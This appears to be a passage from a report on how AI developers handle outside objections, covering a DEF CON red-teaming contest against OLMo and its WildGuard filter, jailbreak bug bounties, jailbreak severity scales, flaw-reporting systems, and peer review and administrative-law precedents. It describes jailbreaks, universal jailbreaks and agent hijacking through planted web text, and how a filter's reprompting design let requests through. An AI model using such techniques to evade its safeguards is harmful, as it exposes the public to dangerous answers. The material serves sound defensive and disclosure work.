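Participants used to software security found the standard of evidence frustrating. Many sent jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, and showed that each had worked once. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 award for an interesting single example and kept $500 for a systematic failure. But people could mass-produce single jailbreaks, and 200 small awards would have used up the whole prize pool. At the end of the day, the panel barred jailbreaks from the $50 tier, so anyone who sent one had to demonstrate a more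 general failure and compete for $500.

One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the security engineer, started by submitting single jailbreaks and resented the panel's refusal to accept them. The engineer earned some $50 awards when that tier opened, then was frustrated again when the panel closed it to jailbreaks. After several conversations with the panel, the engineer demonstrated systematic failures and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. The engineer earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of what the organisers paid out.

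McGregor and colleagues think the engineer would have given up without the small awards and would not have changed methods without the stricter rule. This is their interpretation of one person's behaviour, but it suggests that a first-stage rejection can improve later reports if the sender learns what was missing instead of getting a silent rejection.

Another participant, a policy researcher, studied the documentation more closely than the model itself. The documentation's broad statement of purpose seemed to cover legal advice, so the researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made parts of it up. The panel's quick fix was to revise the documentation to exclude legal advice. The model could still give it, so the change protected only people who read the documentation and followed it.

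McGregor and colleagues call it denylisting when a developer excludes each use after somebody finds it unsafe. Under the opposite approach, allowlisting, the developer names the uses it considers acceptable and treats everything else as unsupported. Safety cases are closer to allowlisting because each is an argument for a particular use in a particular setting. McGregor and colleagues favour some combination of the two approaches.

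Most submissions concerned the filter, a separate model called WildGuard. While reviewing them, the panel also found that its own set-up was more permissive than expected, which no single report had spelled out. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of sending a guaranteed refusal. Many of the reports reflected this choice, which the participants could not see. A reviewer who judges each jailbreak alone and returns it as insignificant could miss a common cause like this, so rejected reports are worth counting by the component they concern.

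The organisers had only three months to prepare and would change several things. They think the most valuable addition would be letting participants label each output as safe or unsafe, since the automatic scoring confused people. They would also provide a report template, better tools for running many tests, and a public board of successful reports, perhaps with unsuccessful ones too. A reputation system would keep out people whose claims contradict their data.

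They were less sure that their methods would work for a wider public. The hackers had similar backgrounds, and the panel could call on legal experts. Reports from doctors, chemists or speakers of other languages would require a wider range of reviewers. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer who cannot judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting it. For the invented chat assistant, this would mean refusing advanced chemistry questions until the company employs somebody who can tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

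The contest shows that layered review can process 200 reports in two days. McGregor and colleagues do not describe a second review of the rejected reports, so the contest does not measure how many valid reports the panel rejected.

### One complaint in two forms

The chat assistant's developer claims that its filter blocks almost all harmful requests, because it stopped 995 of 1,000 in a test. Suppose that a critic disagrees and sends a screenshot of the assistant answering a request for help with a chemical weapon. Another critic makes the same complaint but writes 400 plainly worded harmful requests, sends each one once, and supplies a log of all the answers. The filter let 24 through, or 6%. The contest's rubric separates the two reports:

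| Criterion | Screenshot | Logged test |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Depends on what the answer contains | High, since the failure rate is 12 times the developer's figure |
| Evidence | One answer, and no record of other attempts | 400 requests with every answer |
| Consistency with the claim | No conflict, because the claim allows some failures | Conflict, because the claim predicts about 2 failures |
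| Likely award | $50 at most | $500 |

If the filter misses one harmful request in 200, somebody who sends 200 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. With thousands of people trying, screenshots of answers will appear even if the developer's figure is right. The logged test, however, found too many misses for chance to be a plausible explanation. Allowing for sampling error, the filter probably misses between 4% and 9% of requests like those in the test.

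The developer could reply that the critic's requests differ from those in its own test. That might explain the gap without excusing it, especially if the developer's staff had written that test in the style of the filter's training examples. The developer could use the log to rerun the same 400 requests and publish the result in an afternoon.

The screenshot could still be the more important report. If it shows a workable production route, it refutes the separate claim that such answers give a novice little help, whatever the failure rate. One example is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, although refuting a claim about how often it happens requires a rate. Reviewers should therefore check what the harmful answer contains before sending the report back for more data.

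Outside organisations already publish failure rates for many AI models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how well the safeguards of 54 models withstand jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single attempt would succeed at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures describe deliberate attacks, so they do not contradict a developer's figure for ordinary requests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the rates harder for others to check.

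### What developers accept and pay for in 2026

Most large bounties still apply a software security rule that a flaw must let an attacker harm another user. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded jailbreaks that produce bad content "in your own session" and directed people to another channel. SecurityWeek reported that the separate bounty Google set up for AI products in October 2025 also left out jailbreaks and alignment problems. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes hidden instructions that affect only the person who planted them. It also does not pay for reports of harmful content, which people can submit elsewhere.

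This rule works for stolen data but fails for weapons, because the person who gets a dangerous answer about weapons is the attacker, and the victims may never have used the product.

OpenAI and Anthropic run separate programmes that partly cover this gap. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for harm that falls outside ordinary security, such as when text on a web page takes over a user's AI agent. Jailbreaks are out of scope there too, but OpenAI invites selected researchers to look for them in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that, from a clean chat, got answers to all five test questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI has since made that programme permanent.

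Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of requests. They try to get detailed answers to a set of biological questions that Anthropic shares with them. Anthropic has a newer channel where anyone can report jailbreaks related to hacking in its Claude Fable 5 model.

| Programme | Accepts | Excludes | Top payment |
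|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, leaked company information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology, by application | A prompt that defeats the whole biosafety test | Other subjects | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, biology, by application | Universal jailbreaks | Narrow jailbreaks | $35,000 |
| Anthropic, hacking | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Other subjects | Unpaid |
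| Google, AI products | Attacks on a user's account or data, among others | Jailbreaks, alignment problems | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft Copilot | Security flaws of at least moderate severity | Harmful content | $30,000 |

The $7,500 figure comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and Google's figures come from TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Rewards for universal jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 and raised this to $25,000 in 2025, while OpenAI doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in 2026. Conventional security still pays better, with OpenAI's security bounty now going up to $172,000 for an exceptional finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

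OpenAI and Anthropic pay mainly for universal jailbreaks, so their bounties favor systematic flaws over single examples. Microsoft similarly pays more for better reports. A complete report of a critical code injection flaw earns $30,000 and an incomplete one earns $3,000, the same ten-to-one ratio as the two tiers at DEF CON. Paying less for an incomplete report is gentler than rejecting it, and it shows the sender how much the missing work was worth.

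OpenAI rewards a hijacking attack on an agent only if it works at least 50% of the time. This rule keeps reviewers from investigating flukes, but it can exclude serious attacks. If an attacker plants text that hijacks 10% of the 10,000 agents that read it, the attacker controls 1,000 agents, yet the attack would not qualify. A better threshold would combine the success rate with the number of chances an attacker gets and the harm from each success.

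None of these scopes covers a complaint that a laboratory trial was too short or that a conclusion does not follow from the evidence. Critics have to raise such objections in external reviews or in public. OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories, but only if they create a direct path to user harm and the company can take discrete steps to fix them.

### Reports that nobody outside can count

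OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft give no figures on their programme pages for the number of safety reports they receive, the share they accept or the time they take to answer. Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in AI products by October 2025, but that total does not show how many reports it rejected. So nobody can compile a table for these programmes like the one for curl.

The missing numbers matter because developers use their bounties to support safety arguments. In May 2025, Anthropic listed its bounty for universal jailbreaks among the measures that protected a new model. Suppose a universal jailbreak exists and each participant has an independent 1% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 3% if three people try and 95% if 300 do. A period without a successful report is therefore strong evidence that no such jailbreak exists if 300 people tried,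 but almost none if only three did, so a developer that cites its bounty should also publish how many people took part and how long they spent.

Participants cannot fill the gap themselves because Anthropic requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Anthropic also grades their work by an internal rubric at its sole discretion. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that a company has a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity, and add that OpenAI imposes similar secrecy. They want agreements that keep dangerous details secret but let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed.

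Their essay gives a response time for only one report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. By August 2026, Barton-Cooper had received only an automated reply. The company may have acted without telling anyone, but a sender who receives only an acknowledgement can't tell whether to keep quiet or warn somebody else. The two also tried Google's feedback buttons, which offered no confirmation of receipt and no field for describing a method.

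### Severity scales for jailbreaks

In June 2026, a dispute over one alleged jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Companies and officials had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. On June 30, Anthropic announced the model's return and proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks (Resilient Cyber, *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, 2026).

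The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, informational, to CJS-4, critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score four things:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth: how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into an attack.
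- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum gives a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with the software vulnerability Log4Shell. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same behaviour today scores zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Severity ratings therefore need dates, since an old rating can be too high or, if the technique has since become public, too low.

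Like CVSS, the scale adds up component scores but has a rule that keeps harmless findings at the bottom. A jailbreak that gives attackers only a small advantage can still score points for being broad, easy and public. Posting a difficult technique online instead of keeping it confidential raises its discoverability score from zero to the maximum. This correctly reflects the danger to the public, but if a developer answers reports in order of severity, researchers who keep their findings confidential wait longer. Confidential reports should therefore have their own deadline for a reply.

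Severity also differs from materiality. Suppose the chat assistant's filter misses 6% of harmful requests, but any textbook contains the answers it lets through. The capability gain is zero, and the finding is CJS-0. It still contradicts the claim that the filter stops 99.5% of such requests, so the developer would have to revise that claim. A team that maintains a safety case should record both how dangerous a failure is and which claim it contradicts.

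Other public scales leave more to judgement. Microsoft rates security flaws in AI systems in detail. For example, an injected instruction that steals another user's data is rated critical if the victim does not have to click anything and important if the victim does. But it classes harmful content only as in or out of scope, so its published scheme does not rank new information about chemical weapons above a slur. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

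A shared scale makes ratings easier to compare, but each company may still score its own flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. The company's leadership would have to sign off on any decision to override the expert, and the override would appear in published statistics. MITRE gave curl's critic a similar hearing, and curl's written reasons held up. A developer with good reasons for its ratings would lose little by agreeing to such appeals.

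### A standard report and a shared place to send it

A failure in one company's model often occurs in other companies' models too, but a researcher who wants to report it to five companies may face a different form and scope at each, as well as several confidentiality agreements. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) introduced *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a proposal by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy. They want standard flaw reports, legal and practical protection for independent researchers, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it concerns.

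A useful standard report form for the chat assistant would have fields for the version, a quote of the claim that the failure contradicts, all attempts, and the failure rate. The logged test includes all of this. The person who sent the screenshot would have to leave most of the fields blank and might go back to collect the data, so people can learn from a form some of what the panel taught in person at DEF CON.

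Longpre and others have since built a similar tool. *FLARE-AI* (2026) audited 12 existing reporting systems and found five recurring problems, including channels that are hard to find and forms that collect the wrong information for triage. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released the tool in July with *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). It sends one report to several recipients. At launch it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. Reports can go to CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University, which hosts CERT/CC, the centre's experts review each report and contact the affected companies if they think the report warrants it.

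Google argues that jailbreaks don't suit a disclosure programme. Such a programme assumes that somebody can repair a flaw and then publish it, but Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Each side is right about some flaws. A developer may close a gap in a filter within days, but nobody has a quick fix for a model's tendency to invent court cases.

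Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. It treats a finding as a vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to cause harm, and a specific fix is feasible. Universal jailbreaks can qualify, and Transluce tells developers about them before it tells the public. It classes most of its findings as behavioural flaws. A standard report could use the same labels, so that a complaint about unreliable legal advice is not embargoed as if it were a finding about weapons.

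Wider sharing is also dangerous because, as McGregor and colleagues note, disclosure warns users but gives attackers a guide to unfixed flaws. If a report goes to ten organisations and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is almost 10%. For the most harmful material, the centre could send the full method to the developers whose models it affects and tell everyone else only that the problem exists.

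A central reviewer would also struggle to apply the part of the rubric that depends on documentation. Legal advice was a flaw in OLMo because its documentation seemed to support that use. If another developer had excluded legal advice, the same answer from its model would not contradict its documentation. A central reviewer can judge whether an output is harmful, but somebody must still compare it with each developer's claims.

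Developers may also have a less public reason to stay away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars' warning about documenting risks: "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A dated report from a respected centre is such a record. The companies with the most to hide may therefore be the least likely to participate voluntarily, unless customers or regulators ask them to.

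Total workload could rise or fall. If ten developers each spend eight hours on the same report, the total is 80 hours. If a centre spends the eight hours and each developer spends one more hour testing its own model, the total is 18. But an easier form will also attract more reports, and no time is saved if the developers do not trust the centre's judgement and repeat its work.

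## Peer review under heavy load: records and experiments

Organisers of machine-learning conferences have had some research papers judged twice, whereas neither curl nor the DEF CON panel published a second judgement of the reports it rejected. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Other conferences have tested AI tools for reviewing.

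Peer review resembles a developer's work on objections because conference organisers have to sort more papers than they can examine closely, and reviewers raise objections to each paper for its authors to answer. But organisers also reject sound papers that they find unimportant or have no room for, so rejection doesn't always mean that a paper contains a mistake.

### Submissions and reviewers

Computer science conferences review full papers, and researchers often value acceptance as highly as publication in a journal. Submissions have at least doubled at all five of these conferences:

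| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | About 60,000 (2027) | 5.2 times in two years |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 3.8 times in three years |
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 2.3 times in five years |
| STOC | About 800 (2026) | 1,665 (2027) | 2.1 times in one year |
| AAAI | About 15,000 (2025) | More than 30,000 (2026) | 2 times in one year |

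The ICML figures come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), and the NeurIPS figures come from *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). ICML had 17,886 reviewers in 2026 and NeurIPS had 21,921 in 2025. That is roughly one reviewer per paper, although each paper needs several reviews. ICLR averaged four reviews per paper in 2025, and at that rate it would need 240,000 reviews for 2027. AAAI recruited more than 28,000 people for 2026, nearly three times as many as the year before, and its organisers worried that some would have little experience.

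ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, and people who have never published at a major AI conference to one. Researchers have still accused the conference of rejecting papers arbitrarily. It replied that it had to cull some papers after an influx of poorly written AI-generated work, according to Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026).

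STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, set stricter rules for 2027. The main reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that people can now use AI to make progress on important problems without understanding the problem or the result. Each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name, and the organisers publish every submission. Authors must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work on camera. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

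The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC lists 1,665, which is above that range even with the rules, though nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them.

### Two committees, the same papers

In both NeurIPS experiments, the organisers picked about 10% of submissions at random and gave each to two independent committees. In 2021, the committees did not know that these papers were duplicated. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. The table combines results from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

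| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The chance figure is how often two committees would disagree if they accepted papers at random. In 2021, each accepted 22.7% of papers on average, so they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and these withdrawals count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers.

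Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to personal opinion. They split each 2014 score into the paper's shared quality, the reviewer's general leniency and the reviewer's personal view of the paper. After they removed leniency, personal views accounted for about as much of the variation in scores (1.27 units) as shared quality did (1.28 units).

The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, one picked 29 for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists. Random choice would have produced about one match. This is partly because organisers also consider what will interest a wide audience. But Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they counted citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Rejected papers with lower scores tended to receive fewer citations, but accepted papers' scores did not predict their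 citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

A developer that picks the 30 most important of 1,000 objections after a ten-minute look at each should therefore expect a fairly arbitrary list. A quick look is probably better for removing clearly worthless objections. The developer can then rank the rest more carefully, using estimates of expected loss.

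### Flaws that reviewers missed

Agreement between reviewers does not prove that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both judged papers by the number of references. The number of real mistakes that reviewers overlook is harder to measure than agreement.

The 2021 experiment gives a minimum for how often committees accept papers with a fatal flaw. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers. The two committees made 401 acceptances between them, so at least about 1% of acceptances were of papers with a fatal flaw. The true share could be much higher, because the experiment could not detect flaws that both committees missed.

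The organisers later showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written about papers the two had disagreed on. Many of these papers were borderline, but in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof, a faulty method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical problems. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three were the same. If every flag was justified and the committees worked independently, about 169 of the duplicated papers had ethical problems (23 × 22 / 3), and each committee found only about 13% of them. But many flags may have been mistaken, since reviewers were unsure what to flag. Either way, one committee's failure to flag a paper is weak evidence that the paper had no ethical problem.

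Kim and colleagues cite a direct test of peer review at a major machine-learning conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. If each reviewer had the same one in 79 chance of finding it, four working independently would find it about 5% of the time. That flaw may have been unusually hard to see, but reviewers have missed other mistakes too. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that GPTZero, which makes AI-text detection software, found more than 50 invented claims in ICLR 2026 submissions that several human reviewers had missed.

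Someone who screens objections has an easier task than these reviewers, because the critic has already pointed to the suspected flaw. The low detection rates apply more directly to a reviewer whom a developer hires to read a whole risk report. The chat assistant's two-week trial may be too short even if that reviewer doesn't object to it.

### Trials of AI assistance

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 that covered 44,831 reviews. A system built on language models checked about half of them for vague criticism, questions the paper had already answered and unprofessional remarks, then sent the reviewers private, optional suggestions. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the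 originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

The trial shows that AI can make objections clearer. It does not show whether AI can find flaws that reviewers missed, because the designers built the system to improve existing criticisms rather than add new ones. The system rarely commented on reviewers' misunderstandings because it had to quote a passage that proved the reviewer wrong. Acceptance rates in the two groups did not differ significantly.

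In a 2026 trial, ICML compared two rules for reviewers. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. Kim and colleagues found that reviewers under the looser rule wrote reviews 5.5% to 7% longer, but the average score was 3.31 under one rule and 3.32 under the other, and acceptance rates hardly differed.

This result measures the effect of the rules, which many reviewers broke. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, often because of their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. The trial also did not test whether either group found more real mistakes, and two groups can give the same average score while missing different mistakes.

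AAAI's pilot provides the best evidence about mistakes. In autumn 2025, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review, in less than a day and for under $1 each. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) also used a language model to insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference, then tested the system on them. The system found 64% of the errors, while a language model given a single plain prompt found 43%. The system found 76% of errors in proofs, algorithms and other technical matters, but only 45% of errors about a paper's significance.

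The system left out some of the errors it had spotted when it combined its findings into one review. Its separate assessment of significance identified 82 of the 154 errors about significance, but the final review mentioned only 69. The same could happen when a developer summarises hundreds of objections for its executives, so somebody should check the summary against the full list.

The test did not compare the system with human reviewers or measure how many of its other criticisms were wrong. In a survey of the conference's participants, 46.6% of committee members who responded said the AI review had raised concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely than human ones to contain technical errors and to exaggerate minor issues. The models of late 2026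 are stronger than the one AAAI used.

Newer models do not always give the same paper the same score. Voss describes an October 2026 study from the University of Auckland in which GPT-6-Sol, the most consistent model tested, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. This test is strict, because even a small change in one run's score counts as a failure. A developer that uses a model to dismiss objections should still run it more than once.

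### How often an answer changes a score

After the first reviews, authors can usually reply in a rebuttal. During the three-week rebuttal period at ICLR 2025, 30.6% of reviewers in the control group changed at least one score, as did 31.7% of those who had received AI suggestions. Thakkar and colleagues counted changes to any of five scores, including the reviewer's confidence, so fewer than a third of reviewers changed their overall opinion of a paper. The rebuttals averaged more than 800 words.

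The changes barely increased agreement between separate committees. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the rebuttals and discussion and 0.586 afterwards. If the replies had clearly shown which objections were right, the two committees should have agreed more afterwards. However, some authors put much more effort into one set of replies than the other.

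For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores, and the conference accepted two of those papers. The authors had probably given up on papers that already looked likely to fail, so this doesn't show that failing to reply to the other committee caused the 48 rejections.

Neither experiment recorded which kinds of objection a reply was most likely to settle, but there are hints in both. One ICLR reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, an open language model, and the AI system pointed to a table with those results. This factual answer settled the question at once but led the reviewer to ask a narrower one about a newer version of Llama on a particular dataset.

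Judgements of importance seem harder to change. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior reviewers the other committee's reasoning, the reviewers stood by the original decision in 45% of responses, called the paper borderline in 48%, and said the other committee had been right in only 7%. So a developer can expect publishing the records to settle a complaint about who wrote its test requests, but a critic who thinks two weeks is too short for a laboratory trial may read a careful reply and still disagree.

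FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, makes replies more manageable by having a senior reviewer summarise and prioritise the criticisms. Authors whose papers look promising then submit a revision with their rebuttal. An AI developer could ask an outsider to summarise and prioritise objections to its safety case in the same way. That would save the developer from answering duplicates and keep it from choosing only the easy questions.

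The comparison is limited because most system cards and risk reports never enter peer review. Organisations such as METR review some of them, but no editor can delay publication until the developer answers, so a developer can publish without addressing a serious objection. A conference author who did that would risk rejection.

### The errors each remedy makes

Organisers have several ways to reduce the load, and each tends to reject different good papers and accept different bad ones.

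| Remedy | Good papers it may lose | Bad papers it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on submissions | A productive author's sixth paper, or a newcomer's second | Any within the limit |
| Rejection without full review | Sound work that is badly written or arrives when reviewers are busy | Fluent papers with hidden mistakes |
| Compulsory reviewing by authors | Work that a hurried or unwilling reviewer misjudges | Papers whose flaws that reviewer overlooks |
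| AI screening | Sound work with many minor faults | Papers with errors the model tends to miss |

Submission limits are easy to apply because nobody has to read the submissions, but this also means that they don't account for quality. ICLR's limit for newcomers has the same weakness as the reputation filters on bounty platforms. If a developer allowed each new critic one objection, it might receive each critic's most quotable objection instead of their most serious.

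When a journal rejects a paper without full review because of workload, the rejection can look like a judgement on the paper's quality. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) quotes a letter in which a journal openly said it did not have enough reviewers to consider the paper. The rejection frustrated the authors, but the letter, like NIST's published priorities, made clear that nobody had judged the work.

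An editor can also test a planned rejection by talking to the author. TMLR, a machine-learning journal, reports that one of its editors invited authors to discuss ten papers heading for rejection, and that most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. STOC requires a video partly to check that authors understand their results. Its *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

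That rule makes some sense for a conference, where people come to hear talks and ask questions, but it would be a bad one for safety objections. If somebody uses AI to find a prompt that gets past the chat assistant's filter and cannot explain why it works, the prompt is just as dangerous. A developer can ask for an explanation, but should still run the prompt.

Compulsory reviewing makes the supply of reviewers grow with the number of papers. ICML requires qualified authors to review and can penalise them for careless work. In 2026, it also rejected papers by reviewers who had broken its AI rules, so a sound paper could be rejected because of how its author reviewed other papers. Accusations of AI use can be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five AI-text detectors often mistook human reviews polished by a model for AI-written ones. Even a low error rate would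 lead to hundreds of false accusations at a large conference. Developers therefore shouldn't dismiss an objection because a detector flags it as AI-written.

AI screening makes its mistakes more consistently than a group of people. Cortes and Lawrence argue that some variation between reviewers can be useful, because it keeps the same kind of paper from losing every time. If one model with a blind spot screens every submission, the papers it misjudges have no chance of getting a more favorable reviewer.

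Some organisers have given AI a narrower role for 2027. TMLR limits its AI reviews to whether a paper is sound, and the machine-learning conference AISTATS will use AI reviews to check factual correctness. Human reviewers at AISTATS will see the AI review only after the authors have responded, and people will make the decision. AAAI's results support this division of work, since its AI system was much better at finding technical errors than at judging significance.

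Authors can also use the tools before anyone else sees the paper. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports on an earlier trial at ICML. Among survey respondents with theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. An AI developer could check a draft safety case in the same way and resolve some objections before critics raise them. This doesn't prevent any critic from being heard, but the developer can quietly ignore what the tool finds.

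### A second look at dismissed objections

If experienced committees disagree about a quarter of papers, one screener's dismissal of an objection is weak evidence that the objection is wrong. The NeurIPS figures do not measure the error rate for safety objections. Whether a claim would hold if the objection were true is a narrower question than whether a paper is important, so a screener's personal taste should matter less than a reviewer's. But the answer still depends on judgement, especially when the objection concerns an inference and no test can settle it.

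A developer can reduce the risk by having a second person screen only the objections that the first screener dismissed. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 objections are material, and that each screener recognises 80% of the material ones but also passes 10% of the rest. The first screener sends 121 objections for investigation and dismisses 879, of which six are material. An independent second screener would catch about five of those six, but would also pass 87 that are not material. If screening an objection takes ten minutes and investigating one takes eight hours, the second round takes about 880 hours. At $100 an hour, that is about $18,000 for each additional material objection caught. This is a low price when the objections are to the claim that the assistant gives novices no significant help with chemical weapons, though a high one when they are complaints about its tone.

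A second screener helps less if both screeners tend to miss the same things. Two of the developer's own engineers may trust the same test for the same reasons, so the second screener should come from another field or organisation. The developer could also copy NeurIPS and publish how often two screeners disagree about a random tenth of objections, which would give readers some idea of how reliable a dismissal is.

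## Legal duties to respond to comments and challenges

If a US government agency leaves a serious objection to a new rule unanswered, a court can suspend or cancel the rule. Judges have therefore had to decide which objections are serious enough to need an answer, and their test is close to the definition of a material objection.

### Which comments an agency must answer

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and invite the public to send "data, views, or arguments". The agency must consider these comments and publish a short statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. The Act does not mention replies to comments, but courts have required them. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, cites a 2015 Supreme Court ruling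 that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments".

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, said in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) that a significant comment must raise a point that would be relevant if true and that, "if adopted, would require a change in an agency's proposed rule". An agency need not answer a purely speculative comment that gives no factual or policy basis.

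Under this test, whether a comment needs a reply depends on what would follow if it were right, not on how likely it is to be right. A report of a typing error in the chat assistant's safety case is probably correct, but it needs no reply because it would change nothing. The complaint that the laboratory trial was too short is less likely to be correct, but it would need a reply if it came with reasons. Probability still matters when deciding how long to investigate, as in the expected-loss rule. But a developer who doesn't reply at all because an objection is unlikely to be right is judging it without telling anyone why.

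A request from radio and television broadcasters met the test. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had opened the 6 GHz radio band to new unlicensed devices, and the broadcasters, who already used the band, asked the FCC to reserve a small part of it for mobile licensees. The D.C. Circuit (2021) sent this point back for further explanation because the FCC had not responded adequately to the request. The court rejected every other challenge to the decision, mostly because it deferred to the FCC on technical questions about interference.

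Opponents of two nuclear reactors in Midland, Michigan, failed a similar test. They said the environmental review should have considered energy conservation as an alternative, but did not show that conservation could reduce demand enough to make the reactors unnecessary. In *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the regulator could require a stronger showing before investigating. The case concerned a licence, but the Court took its standard from a dispute over a rule, in which judges had said that a comment must show why an alleged mistake could affect the result.

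### Ohio v. EPA

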